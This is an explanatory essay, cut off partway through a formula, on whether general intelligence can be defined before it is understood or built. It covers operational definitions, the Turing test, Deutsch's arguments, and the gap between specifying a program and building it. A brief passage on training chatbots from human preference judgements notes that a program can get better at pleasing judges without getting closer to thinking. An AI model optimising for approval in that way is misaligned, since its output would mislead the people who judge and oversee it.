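# Can general intelligence be defined before it is understood or built?

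## What is being asked, and what counts as a definition or a solution

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth of ability that people have. Most software does one kind of job, but a general intelligence could switch between arithmetic, cookery and an unfamiliar language, and make some progress in each. People argue about whether such a machine is possible, when it might come, and whether anyone can define general intelligence before understanding it or building it.

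Without an exact definition of general intelligence, it is hard to see how anyone would know that a machine had it. But a definition exact enough to specify what the machine must do in every situation would seem to leave no work to do.

Researchers do run into the missing definition in practice. *What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes three AI scientists who balked at questions about "human-level" AI because they thought the term meaningless or badly formed. The post replies that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one. That is a fair reply, but a footnote to the post weakens it a little by noting that the engineers did have exact measures of progress, such as accident rates and the share of a trip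 that the car drove unassisted, even though they had no exact definition of the goal.

Part of the trouble is that "definition" and "solution" each cover several different things.

### The length of a shelf

The idea of an operational definition comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. He had practical reasons to care about measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his Harvard laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them.

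Bridgman's main example was length. To measure an object, a person lays a measuring rod along it with one end of the rod at one end of the object, marks where the other end of the rod falls, slides the rod forward in a straight line until its first end reaches the mark, and repeats. The length is the number of times the rod fits. In Bridgman's view, someone who can do this for any object knows everything about the meaning of "length" that a physicist needs.

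Bridgman specified in detail how to measure length with a rod. The rod must be at its standard temperature, it must not be a magnet, and a vertical measurement needs a correction for the way gravity distorts the rod. He held that a large enough change in the procedure changes the concept. A surveyor who sights across a valley measures angles between beams of light, and assumes that light travels straight and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Strictly, Bridgman thought, the surveyor's "length" should have its own name. People use one word because the two procedures give the same numbers wherever anyone can use both.

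MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a companion post, lists four operational definitions of AGI, ranging from fooling judges in conversation to being able to do economically important jobs. By Bridgman's standard, these are four concepts with the same name, at least until somebody shows that the same machines meet all four definitions.

Bridgman objected to defining concepts by their properties. Newton, for example, had described absolute time as flowing "equably without regard to anything external". Every operation for measuring time measures only relative time, so Bridgman concluded that absolute time was meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that it does not exist. He later admitted that equating meanings with operations went too far, and most philosophers agree. The more modest idea of an operational definition has lasted, which defines a term by a procedure that anyone can carry out to see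 whether the term applies.

Other things are also called "definitions", and an order for shelves can illustrate the differences between them. Suppose a customer orders shelves 80 centimetres long from a workshop with a computer-controlled saw.

The dictionary meaning of "length" is roughly "extent from end to end". It lets the customer and the workshop understand each other, but it doesn't help when they disagree about whether a shelf is too short. The rod procedure settles that disagreement. A theory of length explains why rods and shelves behave as they do, including why a rod expands when heated and why the measured length of a very fast object depends on its speed. Carpenters made good shelves without most of that theory.

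The order is a specification, a statement of what a program must achieve that leaves open how the program does it. The customer can require every board to be 80 centimetres long, give or take a millimetre, without knowing how the saw works. The program that makes the saw produce such boards is an implementation. An automatic gauge at the end of the line that rejects boards outside the tolerance is a checker, a mechanical procedure for telling whether a result meets the specification.

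In the workshop, a person can say exactly what counts as success, and a machine can check for it, even if neither can cut wood. People who think we can define general intelligence first and build it afterwards have something like this in mind. Their opponents can point out that the order for shelves is exact only because people had already agreed on how to measure length. There is no agreed way to measure intelligence, and developing one may be most of the work.

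### A game in place of a question

The best-known attempt to do without a definition is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?", which seemed to call for definitions of "machine" and "think". He wrote that if those definitions were taken from ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll, which was absurd. He replaced the question with another that he considered closely related and much less ambiguous.

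The new question concerns a party game in which a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. The question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess endgame and a request for a sonnet.

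Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This figure was a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark. He also thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. He was more cautious about an unrestricted version of the test. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed it.

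Turing claimed only that one could imagine a computer that would do well in the game, not that any existing computer would. Nor did he claim that a machine that lost could not think. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and it could then be recognized as a machine at once. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well.

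Many later writers have nonetheless credited Turing with an operational definition of thinking. Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), argues in his introduction to Turing's paper that this is a misreading. If a thinking machine can fail the game, then "thinking" cannot mean success in the game, and success is at most a sufficient sign of thinking. The broadcast supports Copeland's reading. IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing said there that he did not want to give a definition and saw no need for anyone to agree on one.

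The difference between a definition and a practical sign matters when people look for counterexamples. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a reply for every conversation that could occur in the time allowed, and so would pass the test just by looking up its answers. This example refutes the test as a definition of thinking, because a definition has to hold in every case anyone can describe, but it does little against the test as a practical sign, because no real computer could hold or search such a table. Copeland's reading of the text seems right. It also makes the game less useful than people in the AGI debate often want it to be, because a thinking machine might fail the test, so failure can't show that AGI is absent.

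In Bridgman's terms, Turing's imitation game has the form of an operational definition, since people can play it. It defines "plays the imitation game well". Turing declined to say that this is all there is to thinking.

### What it would mean to solve the problem

People who say that a definition of intelligence would "solve the problem" may mean any of three things. *Explaining intelligence* means having a theory of how it works. *Solving it in principle* means having a procedure that would succeed given unlimited computing power. *Building it* means having a system that works on real machines. In chess, for example, a program that searched every possible line of play would play perfectly, but no real computer could finish the search.

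Max Newman, a mathematician who took part in the 1952 broadcast, remarked that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine for the Manchester computer that found the best chess move by analysing every possible variation. The routine would need billions of years to run. Newman added that solving a problem on a machine means solving it within a reasonable time, and Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in the time factor. Copeland reprints the exchange in his introduction to Turing's paper. Newman's routine solves chess in principle, but nobody could play a game against it, and reading its code would teach nothing about how a grandmaster chooses a move.

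People can also build a capable machine without explaining intelligence. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. But they cautioned that there might be a trick that is to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, extremely effective but no help in understanding people. They knew of no such trick at the time. Machines surpassed the best human players in the late 1990s, but this did not produce AGI.

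Turing wanted his rules to admit a machine that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built it largely by experiment. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. His example of the reverse case was Charles Babbage, who had all the essential ideas of the digital computer in the nineteenth century but never finished building one.

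Researchers have not always distinguished building intelligence from explaining it. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who began his career in the late 1970s, told Bawagan (2021) that he and his colleagues assumed that once a machine could pass the Turing test, their work would be done, along with "a whole bunch of other people's work as well". He was assuming that nobody could build such a machine without also understanding intelligence. By 2014 he was arguing that the test encourages superficial tricks.

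The question of whether general intelligence can be defined before it is understood or built has three readings. For someone who wants to explain intelligence, the question is whether a useful definition can come before a theory, as carpenters' measuring rods came before the physics of rods. The evidence for that comes mostly from the history of science.

Asking whether a problem can be solved in principle means asking whether an exact definition of it would already amount to a procedure for solving it, given unlimited computing power. For chess, it very nearly does. Once the rules fix what counts as a win, Newman's routine can be programmed in an afternoon. In this sense, the slogan that to define the problem is to solve it is persuasive if a definition of intelligence would resemble the rules of chess, with a finite number of moves and results that a machine can recognise, but that is a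 large assumption.

For someone who wants to build a general intelligence, the question is whether a definition brings a working machine any closer, and chess suggests that it does not. The rules of chess were complete long before Newman's remark in 1952, yet machines took more than four decades after it to beat the best players. One can consistently believe that an exact definition of general intelligence would contain a solution in principle but give almost no help in building a machine.

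### Exact definitions and usable ones

Precision is one property of a definition and being operational is another, and a definition can have either alone.

A definition can be exact even if no procedure can always determine what meets it. Turing's paper gives an example in its discussion of the limits of computers. Suppose a machine is completely described in a standard notation, and is called *silent* if it will never answer "Yes" to any question. This definition has no borderline cases, because every machine either answers "Yes" at some point or does not. Yet Turing had proved that no machine can correctly sort all the others into silent and not silent. For some descriptions, any machine that tries will give a wrong answer or run forever without answering.

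A tester can put questions to the machine and wait. One "Yes" proves that the machine is not silent, but until a "Yes" comes, the tester cannot tell whether the machine is silent or will answer "Yes" later. The theorem also rules out any mechanical method, however clever, that would settle every case, though people can still settle many particular ones.

The coffee test has the opposite fault. According to MIRI, Ben Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a robot might count as generally intelligent if it could go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee and discovering what the buttons do. Anyone with a robot and a kitchen can try this, but the test doesn't specify which houses are average, how long the robot gets, how many mistakes it can make, or whether its makers may prepare it beforehand.

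Google's driverless car depended on high-precision maps of almost every road it might use, which MIRI's post calls one of a series of "cheats" that a scientist of the 1960s might never have thought of. A robot might similarly make coffee by relying on its makers' scans of a few million kitchens, and two honest judges could disagree about whether it had passed the coffee test.

Stricter rules would remove the vagueness, but a definition can be exact and easy to apply and still miss what people meant by the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, measured hunger as "time since last feeding". Anyone with a clock can apply that definition. But it is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know, and a sick rat can go a long time without food and not want any. Tolman used it because he needed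 to control for hunger in his experiments and could time a rat's meals. He did not deny that hunger was a feeling.

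## The argument that defining general intelligence requires already having it

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks nobody can choose a measure of general intelligence in advance, although Tolman could choose a measure of hunger before he studied a rat. Deutsch argued this in his essay *Creative Blocks* (*Aeon Magazine*, 2012) and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

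In the abridgement of his 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) put online, Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. But he also thought that sixty years of work had brought no progress, and he blamed philosophical mistakes, not slow computers.

Deutsch even offers a rough definition of general intelligence as the ability to create new explanations, which he says people have and apes lack. He thinks a machine with that ability would be a person too. He means more than prediction. Someone who has seen thousands of dates that begin with "19" might predict that the next one will too, but Deutsch was not surprised when dates started to begin with "20", because he knew how calendars work.

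So he can state what the term means, much as a dictionary does for "length". But he claims that nobody can turn this meaning into a specification for programmers, or build a checker for it, without already knowing how to write an AGI.

### The two arguments

The 2012 essay contains two separate arguments for this claim.

1. The specification argument. Someone who wants a program to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit can give the programmers a list of acceptable outputs: 32 for 0, 212 for 100, and so on. Any program that reproduces the list will do, however it works. But suppose the program's job is to find a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. The customer could try to list the acceptable explanations, but then none of them would be new, because the customer would have had to create them in order to write the list.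 Deutsch says that the same goes for every genuine AGI program. Only an algorithm with the right ability would satisfy the customer, and writing that algorithm is the job that the customer wanted the programmers to do.

2. The judge argument. The programmers might hope to avoid designing the algorithm themselves by using an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many programs, keeps the ones that do best on some test, makes altered copies of them and repeats. The Turing test looks like a suitable test. But the process may need millions of verdicts, so a machine would have to give them, and Deutsch holds that a judge in the Turing test needs the very ability that the test is for. To automate the judge, the programmers would already have to know how to write an AGI.

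If the specification argument is right, nobody can specify general intelligence before building it. The judge argument implies a separate problem, which is that nobody would be able to build a test that checks whether a finished system has it.

Deutsch instead wants a theory that explains how brains create explanations and lets programmers tell which algorithms have that ability without running them. He thinks it should start from the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. According to the Oxford Martin School version, without Popper's account nobody can even begin to guess what, in detail, an AGI would have to do. The *Aeon Magazine* essay compares people who hope to create an AGI before they understand how it works to people who expect skyscrapers to learn to fly "if we build them tall enough".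 In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, a recorded conversation, Deutsch says of attempts to prove things about AGI, "You can't prove something about something that you can't define."

This is a lot to ask of a theory. No mechanical method can sort every Turing machine into silent and not silent, and it would be surprising if "creates new explanations" were an easier property to detect. Deutsch can accept this, because his theory would only have to sort the programs that somebody might plausibly write, just as a theory of structures tells an engineer which bridge designs will stand. Still, he wants an explanation of intelligence before a definition that programmers could use, and both before the machine, so the arguments have to show that no other order is possible.

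### Describing an answer without listing it

The specification argument depends on a list of acceptable results, but most specifications give conditions that a result must meet instead. The customer in the workshop gave a length and a tolerance, not a list of acceptable boards. Someone can ask for a prime number larger than any yet known without having one in mind.

In the same way, a customer could ask for a new explanation of dark matter that is good enough for a physics journal to publish, and could write that request without discovering anything in physics. The temperature example makes this easy to miss because, for temperatures, the complete list of right answers is nearly equivalent to the rule for finding them.

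A programmer could even make a crude start on such a request. One program could generate random hypotheses about dark matter while another worked out what each one implied and discarded those that conflicted with the astronomical data. This would be hopelessly slow, but a computer could do all the checking without a human judge. So stating the task doesn't supply the answer.

Agreement with the data is too weak a property for this scheme to work. A formula with enough adjustable terms will fit the measured motions of any set of galaxies without explaining any of them. The customer wants a *good* explanation, but Deutsch, drawing on Popper, writes that there is "no criterion of truth, nor of probable truth", and least of all for explanations. A chess engine searches for checkmate, the definition of which never changes. A person trying to understand something has no such fixed target, because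 the standards for a good answer are themselves ideas that the person invents and revises along the way.

A checker for good explanations would therefore always apply the standards of whoever wrote it. Eighteenth-century Newtonians writing one might well have required every theory of motion to include absolute time, in which case it would have rejected relativity.

Popper's point is a good reply to anyone who offers a formula for good explanations, but a much weaker one to the customer who appealed to a physics journal. Referees have no criterion of truth either. They accept papers that turn out to be wrong, reject some that turn out to be right, and change their minds about what physics should look like. The customer can still ask for an explanation that physicists, after arguing about it, come to prefer to the ones they had before. Newton's theory of gravity would have met that standard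 in its day, though strictly speaking it is false. The request is therefore meaningful even though the physicists' verdict is fallible and open to revision.

Deutsch's view of computers suggests another way to write the order. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by Walker, Deutsch objects to the assumption that his mind is an algorithm, because he takes an algorithm to be a method for solving one particular problem. He prefers to say "I am a computer program." Pinker, a cognitive scientist, agrees and adds that the program might be one for carrying out human thought, however human thought works.

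A customer could order a program that does what a particular brain does, down to some stated level of detail. The customer would not have to list any explanations or have a theory of how people come up with them. Nobody knows how to fill this order, but the same is true of many clear orders. Deutsch could fairly object that the customer has still supplied the algorithm, in a form that nobody can read. Even so, the customer would only need to have a general intelligence to point to, as everyone does, and would not need to understand it.

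### Who can be the judge

The journal's referees and the interrogators in Turing's game are people, and people have the ability that Deutsch says a judge needs. His argument shows at most that people cannot hand the judging over to a machine. It does not rule out a Turing test with human judges. That limit is an inconvenience for someone who only wants to know whether a given system is an AGI, but it matters far more to a builder who needs millions of verdicts.

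One might doubt even the premise that a judge must be able to do what it judges. Many people can recognise a good theory that they could never have thought of, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Deutsch would say that explanations are different because readers can't take them ready-made from a page. In his account, a reader has to guess what the writer means and criticise those guesses, which is the same process by which the writer arrived at the explanation. If he is right, a machine that could understand a new explanation of dark matter well enough to judge it would already be an AGI, though it might produce few new explanations itself. The judge argument depends on this substantial claim about how understanding works.

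Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a partly sympathetic reply to Deutsch, tries to make more progress with an argument about recognition. To apply a rule, one must first recognise the things it applies to. If recognition also followed rules, applying those rules would require further recognition, and so on without end. The post therefore suggests that recognition can't be a matter of rules, or of computation at all.

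This argument would also rule out mechanisms that work. The gauge in the workshop rejects short boards without using a rule about what a board is, because the board physically moves part of it. Image-recognition software is also a mechanism that responds to its input, and it can pick out cats. Deutsch couldn't accept the conclusion in any case, since he thinks a computer can do whatever a brain does.

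By 2019 Deutsch was considering a version with human judges, in which an AI would hone its thinking in conversations with huge numbers of people over the internet. His new objection was that such a project assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer a judge remains unsure whether it is one. Deutsch sees "no reason to expect that". His main concession in the same essay is that we will know an AGI when we see one, but he calls this a "partial ability to recognize success" that will not help anyone create the program.

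The concession weakens the argument considerably. If people can recognise an AGI before anyone has a theory of how it works, then there is at least one way to determine what the term applies to without that theory. The remaining claim, that recognition is useless to builders, depends on whether partial signs of success can guide a search.

In general they can. Turing's theorem rules out a perfect sorter of silent machines, but suppose that someone wants a fairly good one and sets out to breed it. Each candidate sorter looks at a thousand machines and says which are silent. The breeder runs all the machines for a day. Whenever a machine answers "Yes" after a candidate has called it silent, that candidate loses a point. The breeder can never confirm that a machine is silent, and has no test for a perfect sorter, but can still drop the candidates that make the most mistakes of this kind. (The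 breeder also has to penalise a candidate that cheats by never calling anything silent, for example by including some machines that are silent by design.)

Chatbot developers do something similar with human judgement. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot further. The second model need not be an AGI. It approximates the human judges only roughly and makes mistakes, but it has helped to produce much better chatbots. Deutsch's warning still applies, because a program can get better at pleasing judges without getting closer to thinking.

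Deutsch also has a reason to expect partial signs to fail in this case. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. Suppose that two programs get the same middling score in conversation, but one is a single idea short of the jump and the other uses an approach that will never get there. A builder could not tell from the score which one to keep. "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI," according to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

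The evidence for a jump is thin, and in the book Deutsch calls his view a guess and says that he "tentatively" assumes it. In the 2012 essay he argues that since humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that a single idea might be all that is missing. But those differences may work only in combination with a great deal that apes already have. If general intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, a program that acquires those three has made progress, even though it can't yet explain anything.

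### The one time it happened

Thinking has arisen at least once without a definition, a theory or a judge. Natural selection kept whatever left more descendants, and eventually produced people who could do physics. If the comparison with flying skyscrapers is supposed to show that a process cannot produce a general intelligence unless somebody first understands it, evolution is a counterexample.

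In the 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that selection favoured our ancestors' ability to preserve a culture by imitating complicated things their elders did, such as making clothes and fires. He does not claim that it favoured thinking as such. He points out that for hundreds of thousands of years people innovated so slowly that a typical generation saw no benefit from it, so selection can't have favoured innovation. Creativity evolved because this kind of imitation requires it. To copy someone who is cutting a groove in a piece of wood and gathering dry kindling, a child has to work out what each action is for.

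He also considers repeating the process with a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. He does not call this impossible, but he says that if it succeeded it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. He adds that nobody knows how to stop the new minds from settling into a culture that suppresses new ideas. These are serious reasons not to try it, but they do not support the claim that understanding has to come first.

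Evolution is weaker evidence about what engineers can achieve. It took billions of years and a planet, and nobody knows how much of that was necessary. A search with no theory behind it might succeed in principle but never on a real computer, as with Newman's chess routine.

### Training towards a target

In 2019 Deutsch predicted that anyone who wants to create an AGI will have to give up the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it", even though it is useful elsewhere.

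His reason was that an AGI has no fixed criterion for a successful output. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or refuse to play. Chess engines have improved because their programmers confined the search ever more tightly to moves that are likely to win, and Deutsch thinks this removes the thoughts a general intelligence would need. He gives the example of a school that teaches disobedience as a compulsory subject and tests it at the end of term, where pupils would presumably get extra credit for not turning up.

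Developers used the same technique to build the large language models of 2025 and 2026. They first train a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, with the testable objective of making the prediction errors small. Then they reward the model for success on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. The resulting models can hold a conversation on almost any subject, write working software and solve mathematics problems that would defeat most people. If Deutsch was forecasting that this method would produce only systems limited to narrow tasks, the forecast was wrong.

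Some writers see the breadth of these systems as a natural result of their training. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests that networks trained for one task and networks trained as general predictors seem to end up with the same internal representation of the world. A powerful enough program for compressing pictures of newspapers would have to learn to read, because a reader can guess the next word and so needs to store less. The essay also suggests that an oversized handwriting-recognition model, trained on enough handwritten treatises, could hold a philosophical conversation in writing. This last case is a thought experiment, but the reasoning behind it, that a narrow task can require broad abilities, is plausible.

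Deutsch's account of how the human mind evolved supports this more than he seems to notice. He argues that selection for faithful imitation produced creative minds, because nobody can copy complex behaviour without understanding it. If so, training a machine to imitate human writing might do the same. He wrote in 2019 that no AI of the time could imitate in this sense. He distinguishes imitation from "aping", which copies behaviour without understanding and works only for simple things. That distinction is harder to apply to a program that can continue a physics lecture or a legal argument.

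A process that selects for one goal can produce something that pursues another. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet some people take vows of celibacy.

Deutsch can still deny that any of these systems is an AGI without contradicting himself, because his definition was never about how many tasks a system can do. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asks him about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen anyone do this. Deutsch does not count this as creativity. He says that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest also finds its way through an unfamiliar pattern of trees. It can do this because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge about how to turn what it sees into useful behaviour, and the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same place. People sitting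 around a fire and telling a story about a wolf need less sophisticated programming to do so, but they are being creative.

He could describe a language model as a very sophisticated wolf whose knowledge comes from training data instead of genes. But language models do produce stories about wolves, so he needs another way to distinguish a created story from a recombined one.

Deutsch's 2012 essay offered such a sign for chess. In a passage reprinted in ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), it contrasts a grandmaster, who can explain why a knight seemed worth sacrificing and write an exciting book about it, with a program that can only calculate that the sacrifice does not force a checkmate. Programs can now produce the explanation too, so Deutsch would have to argue that they do not produce it for the right reasons.

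His denial would be untestable and not very interesting if no performance could ever count as creative, but he has since said what would change his mind.

### Quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in its author, Deutsch, by live link from Oxford.

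Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades to reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes Altman as adding that "it still just looked like a language model output". Deutsch agreed that this would be enough to convince him.

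This is closer to Deutsch's earlier concession that people will know an AGI when they see one than to a retreat from his claim that an AGI has no testable criterion of success. Altman did not list the acceptable theories of quantum gravity, since nobody has one, and he did not propose that a machine should do the judging. Deutsch did not concede that training a language model could lead to such a result, and he could say what would convince him while still expecting never to see it.

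However, the exchange weakens the specification argument. Altman described an achievement by its properties, without knowing the answer or how a machine might find it, and Deutsch accepted that such an achievement would be a sign of general intelligence. Deutsch had once argued that only the right algorithm would meet the customer's requirement, but here he was willing to infer from the output, and the story behind it, that the machine had that algorithm.

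The story matters to Deutsch at least as much as the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his view that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. A model that found a theory of quantum gravity because a physicist had asked for one would meet only part of Altman's description.

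Windows Central objects that a system might solve quantum gravity but not be much good at anything else, which would make it an odd candidate for *general* intelligence. Deutsch can answer this only if he is right that the ability to create explanations comes all at once and covers every subject. In that case, one deep explanation in physics is evidence of the whole ability. But if machines can acquire the ability one field at a time, success in physics is little evidence of ability in other fields.

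The story is also weaker evidence than it seems. Language models learn from many accounts by scientists of what puzzled them and how they chose their problems, so a model could write a convincing account whether or not it was true. People misremember their reasons too, which is why historians check a physicist's memoirs against the notebooks. A judge of GPT-8 would want to see records of its failed attempts and the problems it considered and dropped, along with some evidence that nobody had chosen this problem for it.

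## Saying what a program must do, and finding the program

Deutsch argued that a customer could not specify an AGI without doing the programmers' work for them. A comic strip that circulates among programmers makes much the same point about ordinary software, joking that a specification "comprehensive and precise enough to generate a program" is called code.

Gabriella Gonzalez expanded the strip into an essay, *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on her blog Haskell for all. She was answering people who claim that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on instruction, can now build a program from a document in English. Her main example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for managing a group of these agents. OpenAI published a specification of Symphony and suggested that readers ask an agent to build the program from it in any programming language they liked. The specification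 lists the fields of the program's records, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task, and in places contains code.

Gonzalez gave the Symphony document to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a version in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages it made no progress on a small test job, creating an empty repository. She concludes that anyone who makes a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably will end up writing code, or English so structured that it might as well be code. The document is already a sixth as long as the version of the program that OpenAI supplied with it, and she compares a longer one to the map in Borges's story that was as large as the empire it showed.

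In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne, who runs workshops on formal specification, disagrees with the same comic strip. In his view, a specification describes a set of programs, and code is one member of that set. Suppose someone asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. Programs that multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 all qualify, whether they run on a website or a phone. If the person would be happy with only a few of these, they can add conditions to shrink the set. They have specified enough once they would be happy with any program left, even if there are thousands.

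Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives the clearest counterexample to the joke. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. The post gives an exact specification of a program that outputs "yes" if the conjecture is true and "no" if it is false. Either a very short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" must meet this specification, but when the post was published nobody knew which, because the conjecture had not been proved or disproved.

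Wayne is therefore right about the logic, and one of Gonzalez's own examples supports him. YAML, a format for settings files, has an extremely detailed specification and a public set of tests, yet she reports that the vast majority of programs that read YAML do not fully conform to the specification. They could not depart from it if the specification were already the code.

But she is right about a lot of the software that people are paid to write. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, explains why in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* He compares a specification to an architect's blueprint, which is useful even though nobody can automatically generate a building from it. Often, he writes, the hard part is working out what a program should do, and the coding is easy after that. Symphony is mostly like this. Once somebody has decided how long to wait before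 a retry, there is hardly anything left to program. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), an essay about software libraries that consist of a specification and no code, suggests that such libraries probably work best for small utilities that need no maintenance.

Lamport adds that some tasks need an algorithm that is hard to find, so a program can take a lot of work to write even when its specification is short. People also build programs without specifying them first. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* points out that nobody has a formal specification of the Chrome web browser, or even of a word processor.

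### Two numbers whose product is 8051

"Find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8051" completely specifies what a program must do. Without "above 1", the program could answer 1 and 8051, and without "whole", it could answer 2 and 4025.5. Checking an answer only requires multiplying the two numbers. For example, 83 and 97 are correct because 83 × 97 = 8051.

The specification fixes the answer completely, but a reader still has to find 83 and 97. The simplest method is to divide 8051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 22 divisions leave a remainder, and the 23rd, by 83, does not. A much quicker method is to notice that 8051 is 8100 minus 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always splits into two factors, in this case 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. The quicker method requires some algebra, but a customer could write the specification without knowing it.

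The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the numbers grow. Suppose someone multiplies two well-chosen primes of 300 digits each. A computer can check the factors in far less than a second, but finding them by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Mathematicians have much better methods, but no known method would find the factors in a usable time on ordinary computers. Much encryption relies on this difficulty.

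### Trying every candidate

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms any correct one in a finite number of steps. If a proposed solution is wrong, the test may reject it or run forever. He later wrote, in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, that one can understand a problem completely "without having any method of solution".

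A single machine can solve every well-defined problem that has a solution. Anything a person can write down can be coded as a number, so the machine can go through 1, 2, 3 and so on and apply the problem's test to each. The test may never finish for some candidates, so the machine switches between them to avoid getting stuck. It tests the first candidate for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. A correct candidate has a place in the list and passes the test in a finite number of steps, so some round will eventually confirm it.

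When there is no solution, the machine never stops. If a customer requests two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8053, which is prime, the machine will keep trying larger pairs. A programmer would limit the search to numbers up to 8053, since neither factor can be larger, but the general method doesn't use such facts about multiplication. No machine can determine in every case whether a solution exists.

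The twin prime program shows that an exact specification need not give a well-defined problem, because no known test can confirm a "yes" given without a proof. The specification could also require a formal proof, which a computer could check line by line. But that would be a different specification, because the conjecture might be true and have no proof in the chosen system.

Some specifications can run as programs in this way. In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, Fuchs (1992) replied to Hayes and Jones, two computer scientists who had argued that specifications should not be executable. One of their examples was sorting, where the output must contain the same numbers as the input and be in order. Fuchs wrote these two conditions in a logic language, so that a computer could sort a list by generating rearrangements until one was in order. This works, but 20 different numbers have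 about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. A computer that checked a billion of them a second could take 77 years to sort the list, while an ordinary sorting program would finish almost at once.

McCarthy knew the general method was bad and compared it to looking for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays". One difficulty was that such a search doesn't measure partial success, so coming close to a solution doesn't help find one. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even when he wrote the paper thirty years earlier, and that he had spent most of his time on methods that used knowledge of facts.

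### The fastest program for any problem

Leonid Levin found a better way to try everything. His search runs all possible programs at once and checks their outputs, giving each program a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of its length. For factoring, this search is as fast as the best method anyone will ever write, apart from a constant multiplier. But the multiplier doubles with every bit of that method's program, so for a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

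Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, got rid of that factor. Take any program that solves the problem. Let t(x) be a proven limit on how long it runs for an input x, and let b(x) be the time needed to calculate that limit. Hutter proved that his algorithm finishes within

5 × t(x) + d × b(x) + c

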